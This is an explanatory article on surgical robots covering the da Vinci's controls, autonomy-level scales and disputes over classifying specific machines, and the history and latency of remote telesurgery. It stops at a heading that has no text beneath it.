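# Surgical Robots: Levels of Autonomy, Human Supervision and the Risks of Remote Operation

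## Surgical robots and the people who control them

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments, a camera or a cutting tool during an operation. The most common kind is used for keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through a few small incisions and sees inside the body through a camera. Surgeons use them to remove gallbladders, wombs and prostates, among other operations. The most widespread model is the da Vinci, which the Californian company Intuitive has sold since 1998.

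Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed da Vinci systems at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, and placed another 546 in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, and more than 20 million patients have had da Vinci surgery in total, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026).

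Robotic surgery is still a small part of all surgery. *Robotics Integration Is Transforming Global Surgical Care* (Sadiq, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) puts the robotic share at 5% of operations in the United States, 2% in Europe and under 1% elsewhere. Those figures come from a 2022 paper, and da Vinci procedures were up about 15% on the year in mid-2026, so the present shares are probably higher. The share also varies a lot by specialty. Healthcare Brew's *How robotic surgery's past is informing its future* reports that robots were used in 15.1% of general surgery procedures in one set of US data for 2018. Price explains some of the difference between countries. A da Vinci costs between $700,000 and $3.1 million, plus at least $100,000 a year for servicing.

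### The parts of a soft-tissue robot

*Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists three main components of these systems. The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a screen. A cart beside the operating table carries the patient-side robot, with its arms, instruments and camera. Another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source, suction pumps and the unit that supplies electric current for cutting and sealing tissue.

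The first-generation da Vinci has up to three arms for instruments and one for the camera, as *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* describes. Hugo, a rival system, has four arms on separate carts around the table, according to *Introducing the New Surgical Robot HUGO™ RAS*. The camera, or endoscope, is a rod with two optical channels, one for each of the surgeon's eyes, so the surgeon sees depth.

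At the console, the surgeon puts a thumb and index finger into loops on each hand control and pinches to close the instrument's jaws (*Robotic assisted minimally invasive surgery* fully describes the older console). One foot pedal switches the hand controls from moving the instruments to moving the camera. Another, the clutch, disconnects the hand controls from the instruments. The da Vinci pedal set in *A novel affordable user interface for robotic surgery training* also has a yellow pedal for cutting and a blue one for coagulation, which seals bleeding vessels with heat.

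Even in an ordinary robotic operation, the surgeon at the controls does not touch the patient. The assistant, the nurses and the anaesthetist are at the table. They and any surgeon in the room make up the local team, which does the tasks that cannot be done from the console, such as swapping instruments.

### From the hand to the instrument tip

Suppose the surgeon moves the right hand three centimetres to the left to draw a thread through tissue. Sensors in the hand control measure the movement in very short steps. In *ARTS* (2026), an open-source research robot that follows da Vinci conventions, the hand control sends its position 500 times a second.

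The computer then cleans up the movement. On the da Vinci, a filter removes hand tremor faster than six cycles a second, and a second stage shrinks what remains by a ratio of up to 5:1, according to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*. The shrinking, or motion scaling, is a simple division:

tip movement = hand movement ÷ scaling factor

The da Vinci's "fine" mode divides hand movements by three, so the three-centimetre pull moves the tip one centimetre. *ARTS* divides by four, which would move it 7.5 millimetres. *Rate of Orientation Change as a New Metric* (2017), a study of needle-driving on a research version of the da Vinci, scaled position but not orientation, so turning the wrist by 40 degrees turns the instrument by 40 degrees. The tool therefore keeps pointing the way the hand points, however small its movements become.

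Motors in the arm carry out the result, and the surgeon watches it on camera and makes corrections. On that machine, as on the clinical da Vinci of the time, the surgeon could not feel how hard the instrument pulled and had to judge tension by eye. An earlier prototype did send forces back to the hand. *Origins of Robotic Surgery* (George, Brand and colleagues, 2018) recounts that surgeons using it kept breaking their sutures, and did better with the feedback switched off and a sharp picture to go by. So the surgeon's control depends heavily on the picture and on how promptly it arrives.

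At 3:1 scaling, moving the instrument tip ten centimetres takes thirty centimetres of hand travel, which is awkward with the elbows resting on a padded bar. A clutch pedal lets the surgeon return the hands to a comfortable position while the instruments stay still. When the surgeon releases the pedal, the instruments continue from where they stopped. *Sensory Glove-Based Surgical Robot User Interface* (2024) explains that on the research da Vinci, the clutch lets the surgeon move the hand control but not rotate it.

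*ARTS* has a similar precaution. An arm reconnects only when the handle and instrument point in the same direction to within ten degrees, because otherwise the instrument would jump. A sensor also detects whether the surgeon's head is in the headset, and the system holds both handles in place when it is not.

All this takes a good deal of computing, but none of it determines where to cut. The FDA says the device is "not actually a robot" because it "cannot perform surgery without direct ...".

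### A robot that cuts to a plan

Some surgical machines are robots in the ordinary sense of the word. Robodoc, which the veterinarian Hap Paul and the surgeon William Bargar developed for hip replacement in the 1980s, belongs to a family of robots that work from medical images. With a bone-cutting robot of this type, the surgeon uses a scan before the operation to decide where the implant will sit, which determines the shape of the cavity. In the operating theatre, the team matches the scan to the patient's bone so that the computer can relate positions on one to positions on the other. The robot then cuts the planned shape without anyone steering the cutter.

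This method suits bone because bone is rigid. If the team keeps the leg from moving, a plan based on a week-old scan still fits. A gallbladder or a loop of bowel shifts and stretches as soon as an instrument touches it, so a person or a machine has to keep revising the plan during the operation. With the da Vinci, the surgeon does this.

### Distance and autonomy are separate questions

People easily confuse remote and autonomous surgery because the surgeon's hands are off the patient in both. The term "telesurgery" has added to the confusion. In 1998 a Belgian team used it to describe a stomach operation with an early Intuitive prototype, and George and colleagues note that it only later came to mean surgery over long distances.

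In current usage, teleoperation means that the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements, at any distance. Telesurgery is teleoperation over a telecommunication network, with the surgeon at one site and the patient at another. Neither term implies that the robot does anything by itself. The surgeon's distance from the patient and the robot's autonomy can vary independently, which gives four basic cases.

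| | Surgeon in the room | Surgeon somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot copies the surgeon's hands** | Ordinary da Vinci operation | Telesurgery |
| **Robot carries out a task itself** | Bone-cutting to a plan; automatic camera movement | Robot under a distant supervisor |

Nearly all robotic keyhole surgery belongs in the top left. If the machine stops, the surgeon can get up from the console and walk to the operating table.

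In telesurgery the surgeon is too far away to take over by hand at the operating table, so a second surgeon usually stands by. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* reports that a surgeon in Belgium used a console 20 kilometres away to remove a woman's womb, while a colleague waited beside the patient in case of trouble. The robot was no more autonomous than if the console had been in the same room.

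The bottom left contains the bone-cutting robots, along with more modest systems that automate one small part of an operation and leave the rest to the surgeon. *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* describes a bladder reconstruction, performed on tissue outside the body, in which the camera moved automatically while the surgeon controlled the instruments.

The last case is the rarest. An early step towards it was NASA's NEEMO 12, one of a series of missions connected with an undersea habitat off Florida. The mission studied "surgeon supervised robotic automation", and in 2007 its robot used ultrasound to guide a needle into artificial tissue in a demonstration shown live at a medical conference. Trauma Pod, a US military project of the same period, aimed to develop autonomous emergency care for wounded soldiers. It produced a successful demonstration but lost its funding before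 the final animal trials.

Distance and autonomy create different risks. Distance makes the operation depend on a network and takes the surgeon away from the table. Autonomy makes it depend on how accurately the software interprets the scene and on whether a person notices its mistakes. When an autonomous robot is supervised from a distance, the risks compound, because the person responsible for catching its mistakes can see them only through the network.

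### How telesurgery began, stalled and revived

Surgical robots were originally meant to let surgeons operate from a distance. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a prototype at the research institute SRI. The plan was for a surgeon at a field hospital to operate, with a medic assisting, on a wounded soldier inside an armoured vehicle as it drove back from the front. In June 1993 the team tested the system from a tent 30 metres away on a mannequin with pig intestines inside. By 1996 a microwave link had increased the distance to five kilometres. Intuitive, founded in 1995, had by then licensed SRI's patents and was testing its own first prototype on animals. A rival company, Computer Motion, built a robot called ZEUS.

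On 7 September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux used a ZEUS console in New York to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 kilometres away. His team called the procedure Operation Lindbergh. It took 54 minutes and had no complications, according to *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*. The latency, the delay between the surgeon making a movement and seeing its result, averaged 155 milliseconds.

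In 1995, a urologist in Milan took a prostate biopsy from a patient five kilometres away, according to *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19*. Marescaux's team later removed a complete organ from a patient across an ocean. Several papers, including *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, call the later operation the first telesurgery on a human being, which is a slight overstatement given the biopsy.

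Canada then developed something closer to a routine service. Mehran Anvari, a surgeon, and his colleagues reported 21 operations, beginning in 2003, in which they used a console in Hamilton to operate on patients in North Bay, Ontario, with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds. There was little activity in the field for more than a decade afterward.

Cost helps explain this, along with the slow networks that Healthcare Brew blames. The 2001 connection was fast enough, but it was a private line whose telecommunications cost George and colleagues put at more than $1 million, which no hospital could pay for a gallbladder operation. A French telecommunications company had donated the line.

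Intuitive and Computer Motion merged in 2003 after a long patent dispute, and production of ZEUS ended soon afterwards. The da Vinci stayed in production, but at first its console and arms were connected only by a direct cable, and it was selling well for prostate surgery with the surgeon in the same room. When surgeons tested a da Vinci over long distances in 2008, operating on pigs in California, the delay was 450 milliseconds from Denver and 900 from Cincinnati, and parts of the video were lost on the longer route.

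Both obstacles have since shrunk. Public lines are now cheaper than the private line used in 2001 and have shorter delays. Key Intuitive patents began to expire in 2016, which let in competitors, and *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* links the revival to new, less expensive robots with built-in telecommunication. The operations it reports, between Asia and the Middle East, had an average delay of 164 milliseconds over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres. That is almost the same delay as in 2001 over about twice the distance. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* reports that Chinese hospitals have used two Chinese robots to operate on patients remotely, and that specialists held a consensus conference on telesurgery in Florida in February 2024. As of October 2025, however, the FDA had not approved any device for long-distance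 telesurgery.

### Commanding, approving and watching

"A human is in control" can mean at least three different things, depending on how autonomous the robot is. Suppose a robot can sew up a cut in the bowel.

The surgeon may command the robot, usually by moving hand controls that guide the needle. Some robots have also taken spoken commands. AESOP, a camera holder that Computer Motion sold in the 1990s, moved the endoscope this way. The surgeon may instead approve each stitch, in which case the computer marks on the screen where it would put the next one and the robot sews only after the surgeon accepts. Or the surgeon may watch, keeping a hand near the stop button while the robot continues from stitch to stitch.

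Commanding and approving both put a human in the loop, because the robot does not act until a person has said so. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over.

The roles differ in what the robot does when the person does nothing. Under command the instruments stay where they are, under approval the robot finishes the approved step and then waits, and under supervision it carries on. A surgeon who looks away for five seconds delays the work by five seconds under command, but may miss a mistake under supervision.

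How much control a surgeon has through approval depends on the size of the step being approved. A surgeon who approves each stitch can object every time, while one who approves the plan for a whole hip cavity makes a single decision and then only watches, however the arrangement is officially described. A surgeon can also have all three roles in one operation, commanding the instruments, approving a line of stitches and monitoring an automatic camera. Anyone formally grading a robot's autonomy therefore has to specify the task.

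## How surgical robots are classified by autonomy

A surgical robot's level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a surgical task it plans, decides and carries out without a person. In a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale, which they called "one possible framework". Most later scales build on it. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, by Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; a different Yang), still used the same six levels in July 2026.

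### From Level 0 to Level 5

The levels differ in who does four jobs: planning an action, choosing between possible plans, carrying the action out, and monitoring how it goes.

A Level 0 robot has no autonomy. The da Vinci is at this level because its instruments only follow the surgeon's hand movements. Yang and colleagues also put motion scaling at Level 0, since an instrument that moves a third as far as the surgeon's hand is still making the movement the surgeon intended.

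Level 1 is robot assistance. The surgeon steers the whole time, but the robot guides or limits the movement. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues give the example of Mako, a robot for knee and hip replacement. The surgeon moves the tool, and the robot resists if it strays towards bone or tissue outside the surgical plan.

At Level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon hands over one task with a definite start and end. In Yang and colleagues' example, the surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches. The AquaBeam, a machine already in hospitals, treats enlarged prostates in much the same way. The surgeon outlines the prostate on an ultrasound image, then a robotically controlled jet of water removes the tissue.

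At Level 3, conditional autonomy, the robot proposes one or more strategies, and the surgeon picks, changes or approves one. The ARTAS hair-transplant robot, for example, finds and tracks individual hair follicles and lines up its tool to remove each at the best angle.

A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises. Yang and colleagues compare it to a resident, a surgeon in training who operates under a senior colleague's supervision. No hospital uses such a robot. Attanasio and colleagues describe an early laboratory step towards one, in which a probe on a da Vinci arm felt for a hard lump, representing a tumour, in artificial tissue. The robot then cut out the lump and sealed the wound with glue, without help from the operator. It removed the lump successfully half the time.

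A Level 5 robot could perform a whole operation with no human in charge. In the broadest reading, it could perform every operation a general surgeon can. Yang and colleagues called this science fiction in 2017.

The editorial does not assign all four jobs at every level. The table fills the gaps using the fuller definitions from a later scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

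| Level | Who plans | Who chooses | Who acts | Who monitors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon | da Vinci |
| 1: Robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot guiding or limiting movement | Surgeon, with help from the robot | Mako |
| 2: Task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for one task | Robot and surgeon | AquaBeam |
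| 3: Conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon | ARTAS |
| 4: High autonomy | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon supervising | Tumour-removal prototype |
| 5: Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot | None |

Levels 0 and 1 are forms of command, and supervised autonomy covers Levels 2 to 4. But *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) uses the term "supervised autonomy" only for Level 3. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) has only four grades (direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy), so the term covers a wider range there than in Nagy and Haidegger's paper.

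### The debt to self-driving cars

The surgical levels are adapted from SAE J3016, a standard the Society of Automotive Engineers first published in 2014. Both scales run from 0 to 5, and several of the level names are nearly the same, but their meanings differ more than the names suggest.

In cars, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A driver at Level 2 has to watch the road all the time, but at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was built for, so a Level 4 taxi can drive with no one at the wheel. A Level 4 surgical robot would still have a surgeon standing by to supervise it.

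"Conditional" also means something different for surgical robots than for cars. A Level 3 car drives itself on condition that the driver takes over when asked, whereas a Level 3 surgical robot acts on condition that the surgeon has approved its plan. Yang and colleagues wrote that a Level 3 surgical robot can work "without close oversight", which is closer to the meaning for cars. But their example is a powered artificial leg, which adjusts to the wearer's movements without needing the wearer's attention. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, the wearer can still monitor the device.

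*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares anatomy to the highway, surgical instruments to the car and surgical technique to the style of driving, and finds that most of the difficulty lies in the anatomy. Anatomy varies from patient to patient, moves with every breath and deforms under the instrument, and different organs can have a similar texture. A car's level of autonomy is also fairly informative because driving is a single activity, whereas surgical robots drill, sew, cut and inject. Yang and colleagues themselves considered the range of tasks, settings and risks "practically limitless".

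### Forty-nine robots on the American market

To find out how many robots at each level the FDA had allowed onto the market, Lee and colleagues downloaded all decisions since January 2015 from two of the agency's databases. One covers 510(k) clearances, for which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other covers De Novo requests, for devices with no such predecessor. They also searched the FDA's register of device identifiers for surgical or interventional robots, and ran the last search on 11 December 2023. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records, which one researcher screened by hand.

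Lee and colleagues counted a device as a surgical robot only if it had a computer-controlled moving part that positions or manipulates an invasive surgical instrument. This excluded radiotherapy robots, which make no incision, and navigation systems that show the surgeon where to go but have no motorised part. They treated successive models of a robot as one robot.

The final list contained 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3, with none higher. The FDA had recognised machine learning in two of them: Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery, and Cirq, from the German company Brainlab. It helped with tasks such as moving the camera, taking measurements and matching images to the patient. The makers of three other robots advertised machine learning on their websites, but it did not appear in the FDA summaries.

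Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. TSolution One, a bone-cutting robot that works much as Robodoc did, reached Level 3 without machine learning, while Cirq uses machine learning but is at Level 1.

The other two robots at Level 3 were ARTAS, which harvests hair, and the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide. These two and the bone-milling robot are the most autonomous machines on the market. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the 6% figure and describes these systems as able to suture or manipulate tissue, but none of the three is intended for either task.

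Lee and colleagues graded each robot by its most autonomous function, which also affects the totals. They rated Senhance Level 2, apparently because it can move its own camera, even though the surgeon moves the instruments by hand, as on a da Vinci.

### The same robot at Level 0 and Level 1

The 42 robots that Lee and colleagues place at Level 1 include the da Vinci, which is Level 0 under Yang and colleagues' definitions. The levels differ because Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without any robotic equipment, so their Level 1 includes both ordinary teleoperation and machines like Mako that restrain the surgeon's hand. The two scales roughly agree from Level 2 upwards.

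This has led to confusing statements in recent papers. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (January 2026) puts most commercial systems at Level 0, while *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* (December 2025) puts most of them at Level 1. Both are right on the scale they use. Someone who read Attanasio and colleagues, who describe commercial surgical robots as "solidly resting at Level-0", and then read Lee and colleagues might well conclude, wrongly, that the whole industry had moved up a level.

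The reason for starting at 1 is that international standards treat some degree of autonomy as part of what makes a machine a medical robot, so a robot with none would be a contradiction. The FDA accepts that the da Vinci has no autonomy but denies that it is really a robot. Unlike Lee and colleagues' version, Yang and colleagues' version keeps a distinction that is useful to surgeons, between a machine that copies the surgeon's hand movements and one that can resist them.

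### Grading each function separately

A single number has to squeeze four jobs into one grade. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), also known as IEC TR 60601-4-1, keeps them apart. Its working group started from the robotics standard ISO 8373, in which autonomy means that a machine can do its job from what it senses, with no person stepping in. The group thought this definition might need refining. The report describes a machine's degree of autonomy by four functions:

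- monitoring the patient, the surroundings and the machine itself
- generating options for what to do next
- selecting one of them
- executing it

*Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) writes this as

DoA = F{G, E, M, S}

where DoA is the degree of autonomy and the letters stand for generate, execute, monitor and select. The result runs from 0 for a fully manual system to 1 for a fully autonomous one. F is not one fixed formula. The IEC report offers three methods, one that describes the functions in words, one that is binary, and one that gives them weights.

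It helps to look at the individual functions because a single score can hide differences in risk. Suppose each of the four functions scores 1 if the machine performs it and 0 if a person does, and the scores are averaged with equal weights for illustration. A robot that mills a cavity designed by the surgeon scores 1 for executing and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.25. A planning program that designs the cavity and leaves the surgeon to cut it by hand also averages 0.25, but the robot can drill into a nerve, while the program can only give the surgeon a bad plan. The four functions can be divided between machine and person in sixteen ways, which is too many for a six-level scale to distinguish.

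The IEC report applies its method to a bone-reshaping robot, a teleoperated surgical robot and an automated external defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to correct certain life-threatening heart rhythms. Many medical devices, like the defibrillator, have some autonomy but are not robots. The report is guidance for manufacturers and sets no requirements.

IEC is developing a replacement, TS 80601-4-1, with the same main title, *Medical electrical equipment*. It will classify "level of autonomy" instead of "degree of autonomy" and will cover medical software as well as machines. IEC registered the project on 1 April 2026, and a working group has prepared a draft. The new document may give surgery an official counterpart to the car standard, which *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) noted was missing.

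Other recent proposals simplify, subdivide or replace the scale. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reduces it to three levels for medical AI agents, from assistants that answer a clinician's questions to systems more independent than any that fully exist yet. Dentists have needed finer divisions, so *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* splits Level 2 by whether the dentist first positions the arm in the patient's mouth or the robot gets there by itself. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (July 2026) replaces the single grade with separate assessments of what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can continue without human input, and who approves risky actions and is responsible for them.

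### Four robots on two scales

The classifications below apply the definitions from Yang and colleagues' 2017 scale and Lee and colleagues' 2024 scale to four machines.

| Machine | 2017 scale | 2024 scale | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci, teleoperated | 0 | 1 | Where the scale starts |
| TSolution One, cuts bone | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Whether the surgeon or the software makes the plan |
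| AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 2 | 2 | None until its successor added AI planning |
| STAR, a research robot that sews bowel | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Who decides where the stitches go |

The bone-cutting robot is the hardest to classify. Lee and colleagues rate it Level 3 because its planning software designs a procedure for the individual patient and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. But if the surgeon uses the scan to decide where the implant will sit, as surgeons did with Robodoc, then the surgeon has made the important part of the plan and the robot belongs at Level 2. Lee and colleagues also define a Level 3 robot as one that keeps updating its strategy during the operation, but they don't mention this ability in their entry for TSolution One.

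Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate active bone-milling robots higher, at Level 4, arguing that the machine removes the bone rather than the surgeon's hand. That is also true at Level 2. This rating looks too high, because Yang and colleagues' Level 4 requires the robot to make medical decisions, and a robot that follows an approved plan makes none. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish "automatic" behaviour, which is predictable and adapts only slightly, from "autonomous" behaviour, which involves replanning when circumstances change. By this distinction, a robot milling to a fixed plan is mostly automatic.

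The AquaBeam water-jet robot was easy to classify, and both Attanasio and colleagues and Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2. Its successor, HYDROS, is harder to place because its software identifies the boundary of the prostate and the points where treatment should start and end. According to Innolitics' *HYDROS Robotic System*, the surgeon reviews these landmarks and adjusts them on a touchscreen before the robot cuts. This seems to fit Level 3, in which the machine makes a plan and a human approves it. But the product description in Medical Design Development's *FDA Clears Procept's Robotic Surgical Platform for 'Aquablation' Therapy* supports either level, since the AI can "suggest an optimal treatment plan" and the robot then carries out a "surgeon-defined" one. The level arguably depends on whether the surgeon changes the landmarks enough to define the plan or just approves them after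 a brief look.

The level assigned to STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, depends on the version. Attanasio and colleagues place it at Level 2 when the surgeon draws the suture line and the robot works out the individual stitches. They reserve Level 3 for systems that plan the suture themselves, although in one of their Level 3 examples the surgeon still marks the area to work on. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* rates STAR at Level 3 outright, on the grounds that it needs only human approval of its plan.

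Researchers can disagree about the autonomy level of even a small automatic movement. CorPath is a robot that doctors control with joysticks to steer wires through blood vessels. One of its functions rotates the wire when the doctor pulls it back, which makes the next turn easier to find. Attanasio and colleagues discuss this function under Level 1, as a form of assistance, while Lee and colleagues count CorPath's automated movements as Level 2.

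### Whether a higher level means more danger

Levels of autonomy are a very poor way to compare the safety of two actual robots. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to grow as human oversight declined and robots did more of the perceiving and deciding, but this is plausible only as a general tendency.

A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk to the patient. If the hair-transplant robot, at Level 3, makes a mistake, the patient will probably lose a graft or gain a small scar. When a surgeon uses a da Vinci, at Level 0, a slip near a major artery can be fatal. Lee and colleagues concede that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific".

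The surgeon's distance from the patient does not affect the autonomy level. A Belgian surgeon who removed a womb from 20 kilometres away was working at Level 0, although a network fault could have cut off the controls.

Speed matters because it determines how long anyone has to react. The time available is roughly

time = distance to the structure at risk ÷ speed of the tool

Two robots could both be at Level 2, with a surgeon watching, but give the surgeon different amounts of time to intervene. If a cutter is two millimetres from a nerve and moving towards it at one millimetre a second, the surgeon has two seconds to stop it. At ten millimetres a second, the surgeon has a fifth of a second and is unlikely to react in time.

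The definitions of Levels 2 to 4 also assume that the supervisor can see a mistake and stop it. They don't address whether the view is good enough or whether the mistake is visible at all. The IEC report has separate clauses on the operator's awareness of the situation, on reaction time and on whether the operator can detect a malfunction. It warns that airlines often introduced autonomy to reduce risk, but that the added autonomy was a major contributor to numerous fatal accidents.

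More autonomy can also reduce risk. Attanasio and colleagues cite an experiment in which compensating for the motion of a beating heart cut missed targets in a suturing task by a third. Gumbs and colleagues regard the pacemaker as Level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. That is a higher level than any surgical robot on sale, but the levels do not measure danger. Attanasio and colleagues say the pacemaker is acceptable because its mechanism is simple enough for engineers to examine its failures extensively.

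Nagy and Haidegger address part of the problem by adding two scales, each from 1 to 5, for the difficulty of the surroundings and of the task. Moving pegs on a training board scores 1 on both. Living tissue with its full natural movement scores 5 for surroundings, and stopping a sudden bleed scores 5 for the task. Unlike the level of autonomy, these scales distinguish a robot that sews a silicone pad from one that sews a patient, but they leave out distance and speed.

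Defenders of the levels can reply that they were never meant to measure risk. The full title of the 2017 editorial by Yang and colleagues refers to regulatory, ethical and legal considerations, and they said they wanted to stimulate discussion. They were interested in which approval route a robot should take, and cited a survey in which bringing a device to market cost about $31 million on average through the 510(k) route and $94 million through premarket approval, the strictest one. They also worried that a robot at Level 5, and possibly Level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. As one solution, they suggested that the FDA could certify the machine and the medical profession could license it, as it does human surgeons. For these purposes it makes sense to ask which decisions have passed from the doctor to the machine. They also noted that Level 3 could mean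 very different things for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one, so they did not expect the number to be enough by itself.

This is a good defence of the levels, and HYDROS illustrates it. The robot still removes prostate tissue with a water jet, as the AquaBeam did, but software now produces the first draft of the plan. A move from Level 2 to Level 3 would draw a reviewer's attention to that change. Lee and colleagues are concerned about "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes, each cleared by comparison with an earlier device, adds up to a very different machine. The FDA's risk classes are too broad to reveal this. The FDA's clearance letter of October 2025 and its letter of July 2026 both put HYDROS in Class II, the moderate-risk category that covers all the surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' review.

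Robots with more autonomy already seem somewhat more likely to have clinical evidence. All three Level 3 robots in the review had clinical test data in their FDA documents, as did three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The review included too few robots at the higher levels to prove much.

The defence does not help a hospital that wants to know whether a robot is safe to use. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, from October 2026, notes that autonomy is rarely all-or-nothing across a whole procedure and that researchers increasingly assess it task by task. *The robotic PIANO*, from the same month, proposes that every automated function come with a statement of the conditions it needs, how it can fail, how control returns to a person, who may override it and who is accountable. For a bone-cutting robot, the statement would include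 what the cutter does if the patient's leg moves, which an autonomy level of 2 or 3 does not specify.

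## How remote control works and what delay does to it

In telesurgery, a network replaces the cable between the surgeon's console and the patient-side robot, which delays both the commands going to the robot and the video coming back. The total delay is often only a few tenths of a second, but that is enough to change how a surgeon works.

### One movement, there and back

The surgeon's console measures the hand's movement and sends each measurement in a packet, a small block of data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a research console that sends about 1,000 packets a second, each holding the latest change in the hand's position. The console uses UDP, an internet protocol that does not resend lost packets. A replacement would arrive too late, because the hand would already have moved.

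The packets pass through a chain of routers to the patient's hospital, where a computer converts them into angles for the robot's joints. Motors then turn the joints to those angles, which moves the thread.

The endoscope films this, and an encoder compresses the video so that it fits through the connection. A decoder at the surgeon's end rebuilds the picture, and the surgeon sees the thread move only when the screen displays it. If the whole trip takes 170 milliseconds (ms), the console has sent another 170 packets in that time, all based on hand movements the surgeon made while looking at an outdated picture.

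Some packets never arrive (packet loss), and others arrive at uneven intervals (jitter). The receiver can smooth out jitter by holding packets briefly before using them, but this adds latency.

Video needs far more bandwidth than commands, so when bandwidth falls, the system has to either delay the picture or make it less sharp. In *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2025) chose to make it less sharp. Their surgeons sat in Beijing and operated on pigs 3,000 kilometres away in Sanya, normally with 15 to 20 megabits per second. At 1 to 5 megabits per second, they could still stop the bleeding from a torn vein or artery. The vein was harder because blood hid the hole, whereas the jet of blood from the artery showed where the tear was. At 0.7 megabits per second, the surgeons had so much trouble identifying tissue that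 the team could not run the tests.

### Adding up the delay

The latency is a sum:

latency = hand sensing + network out + robot movement + camera + encoding + network back + decoding + screen

Many published figures for delay cover only part of it. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, by an industry group (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025), separates network latency, the round trip across the network, from "teleoperation latency", the time between moving the hand control and seeing the instrument move. The surgeon experiences teleoperation latency.

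Wang, Ai and colleagues measured a total delay of about 170 ms, of which the network accounted for 49.5 ms. The other 120 ms or so came from the robot, the camera and the video equipment, and would have been present even if the surgeon had been in the next room. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, put the equipment delay at 150 ms for another Chinese robot, the MicroHand S.

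Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2021), in *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, took the video half of the loop apart, using a line between two hospitals 150 kilometres apart:

29 ms (camera and screen) + 61 ms (encoding and decoding) + 2 ms (network, one way) = 92 ms

This figure leaves out the outgoing command and the robot's movement. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, which tested a prototype from the same manufacturer, reports that the mechanical delay is usually under 100 ms. If the two machines were alike, a surgeon on this line would have waited up to about 194 ms, including only 4 ms from the network.

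Adding up delay figures from different papers risks counting the same delay twice, because the components can overlap. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, list 20 ms for video coding and 21 ms for video display, without explaining whether the second includes the first. Even if the two are separate, they total 41 ms, only about a third of the equipment delay in the pig operations, which used the same model of robot, so the list leaves out most of that delay.

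*Expanding Surgical Frontiers Across the Pacific Ocean* (Patel, Dohler and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons near Orlando operated on pigs in Shanghai with a "total latency" of 296 ms. That figure includes 262 ms of network delay and 34 ms of video coding, but no time for the robot's movement.

| Reported by | Latency | Network | Video coding | Camera and screen | Robot movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
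| Wang, Ai and colleagues | 170 ms | Both ways | Included | Included | Included |
| Morohashi and colleagues | 92 ms | One way | Included | Included | Left out |
| Tai and colleagues | 38 ms | Both ways | Listed separately | Display listed separately | Left out |
| Patel and colleagues | 296 ms | Both ways | Included | Left out | Left out |

### What distance costs

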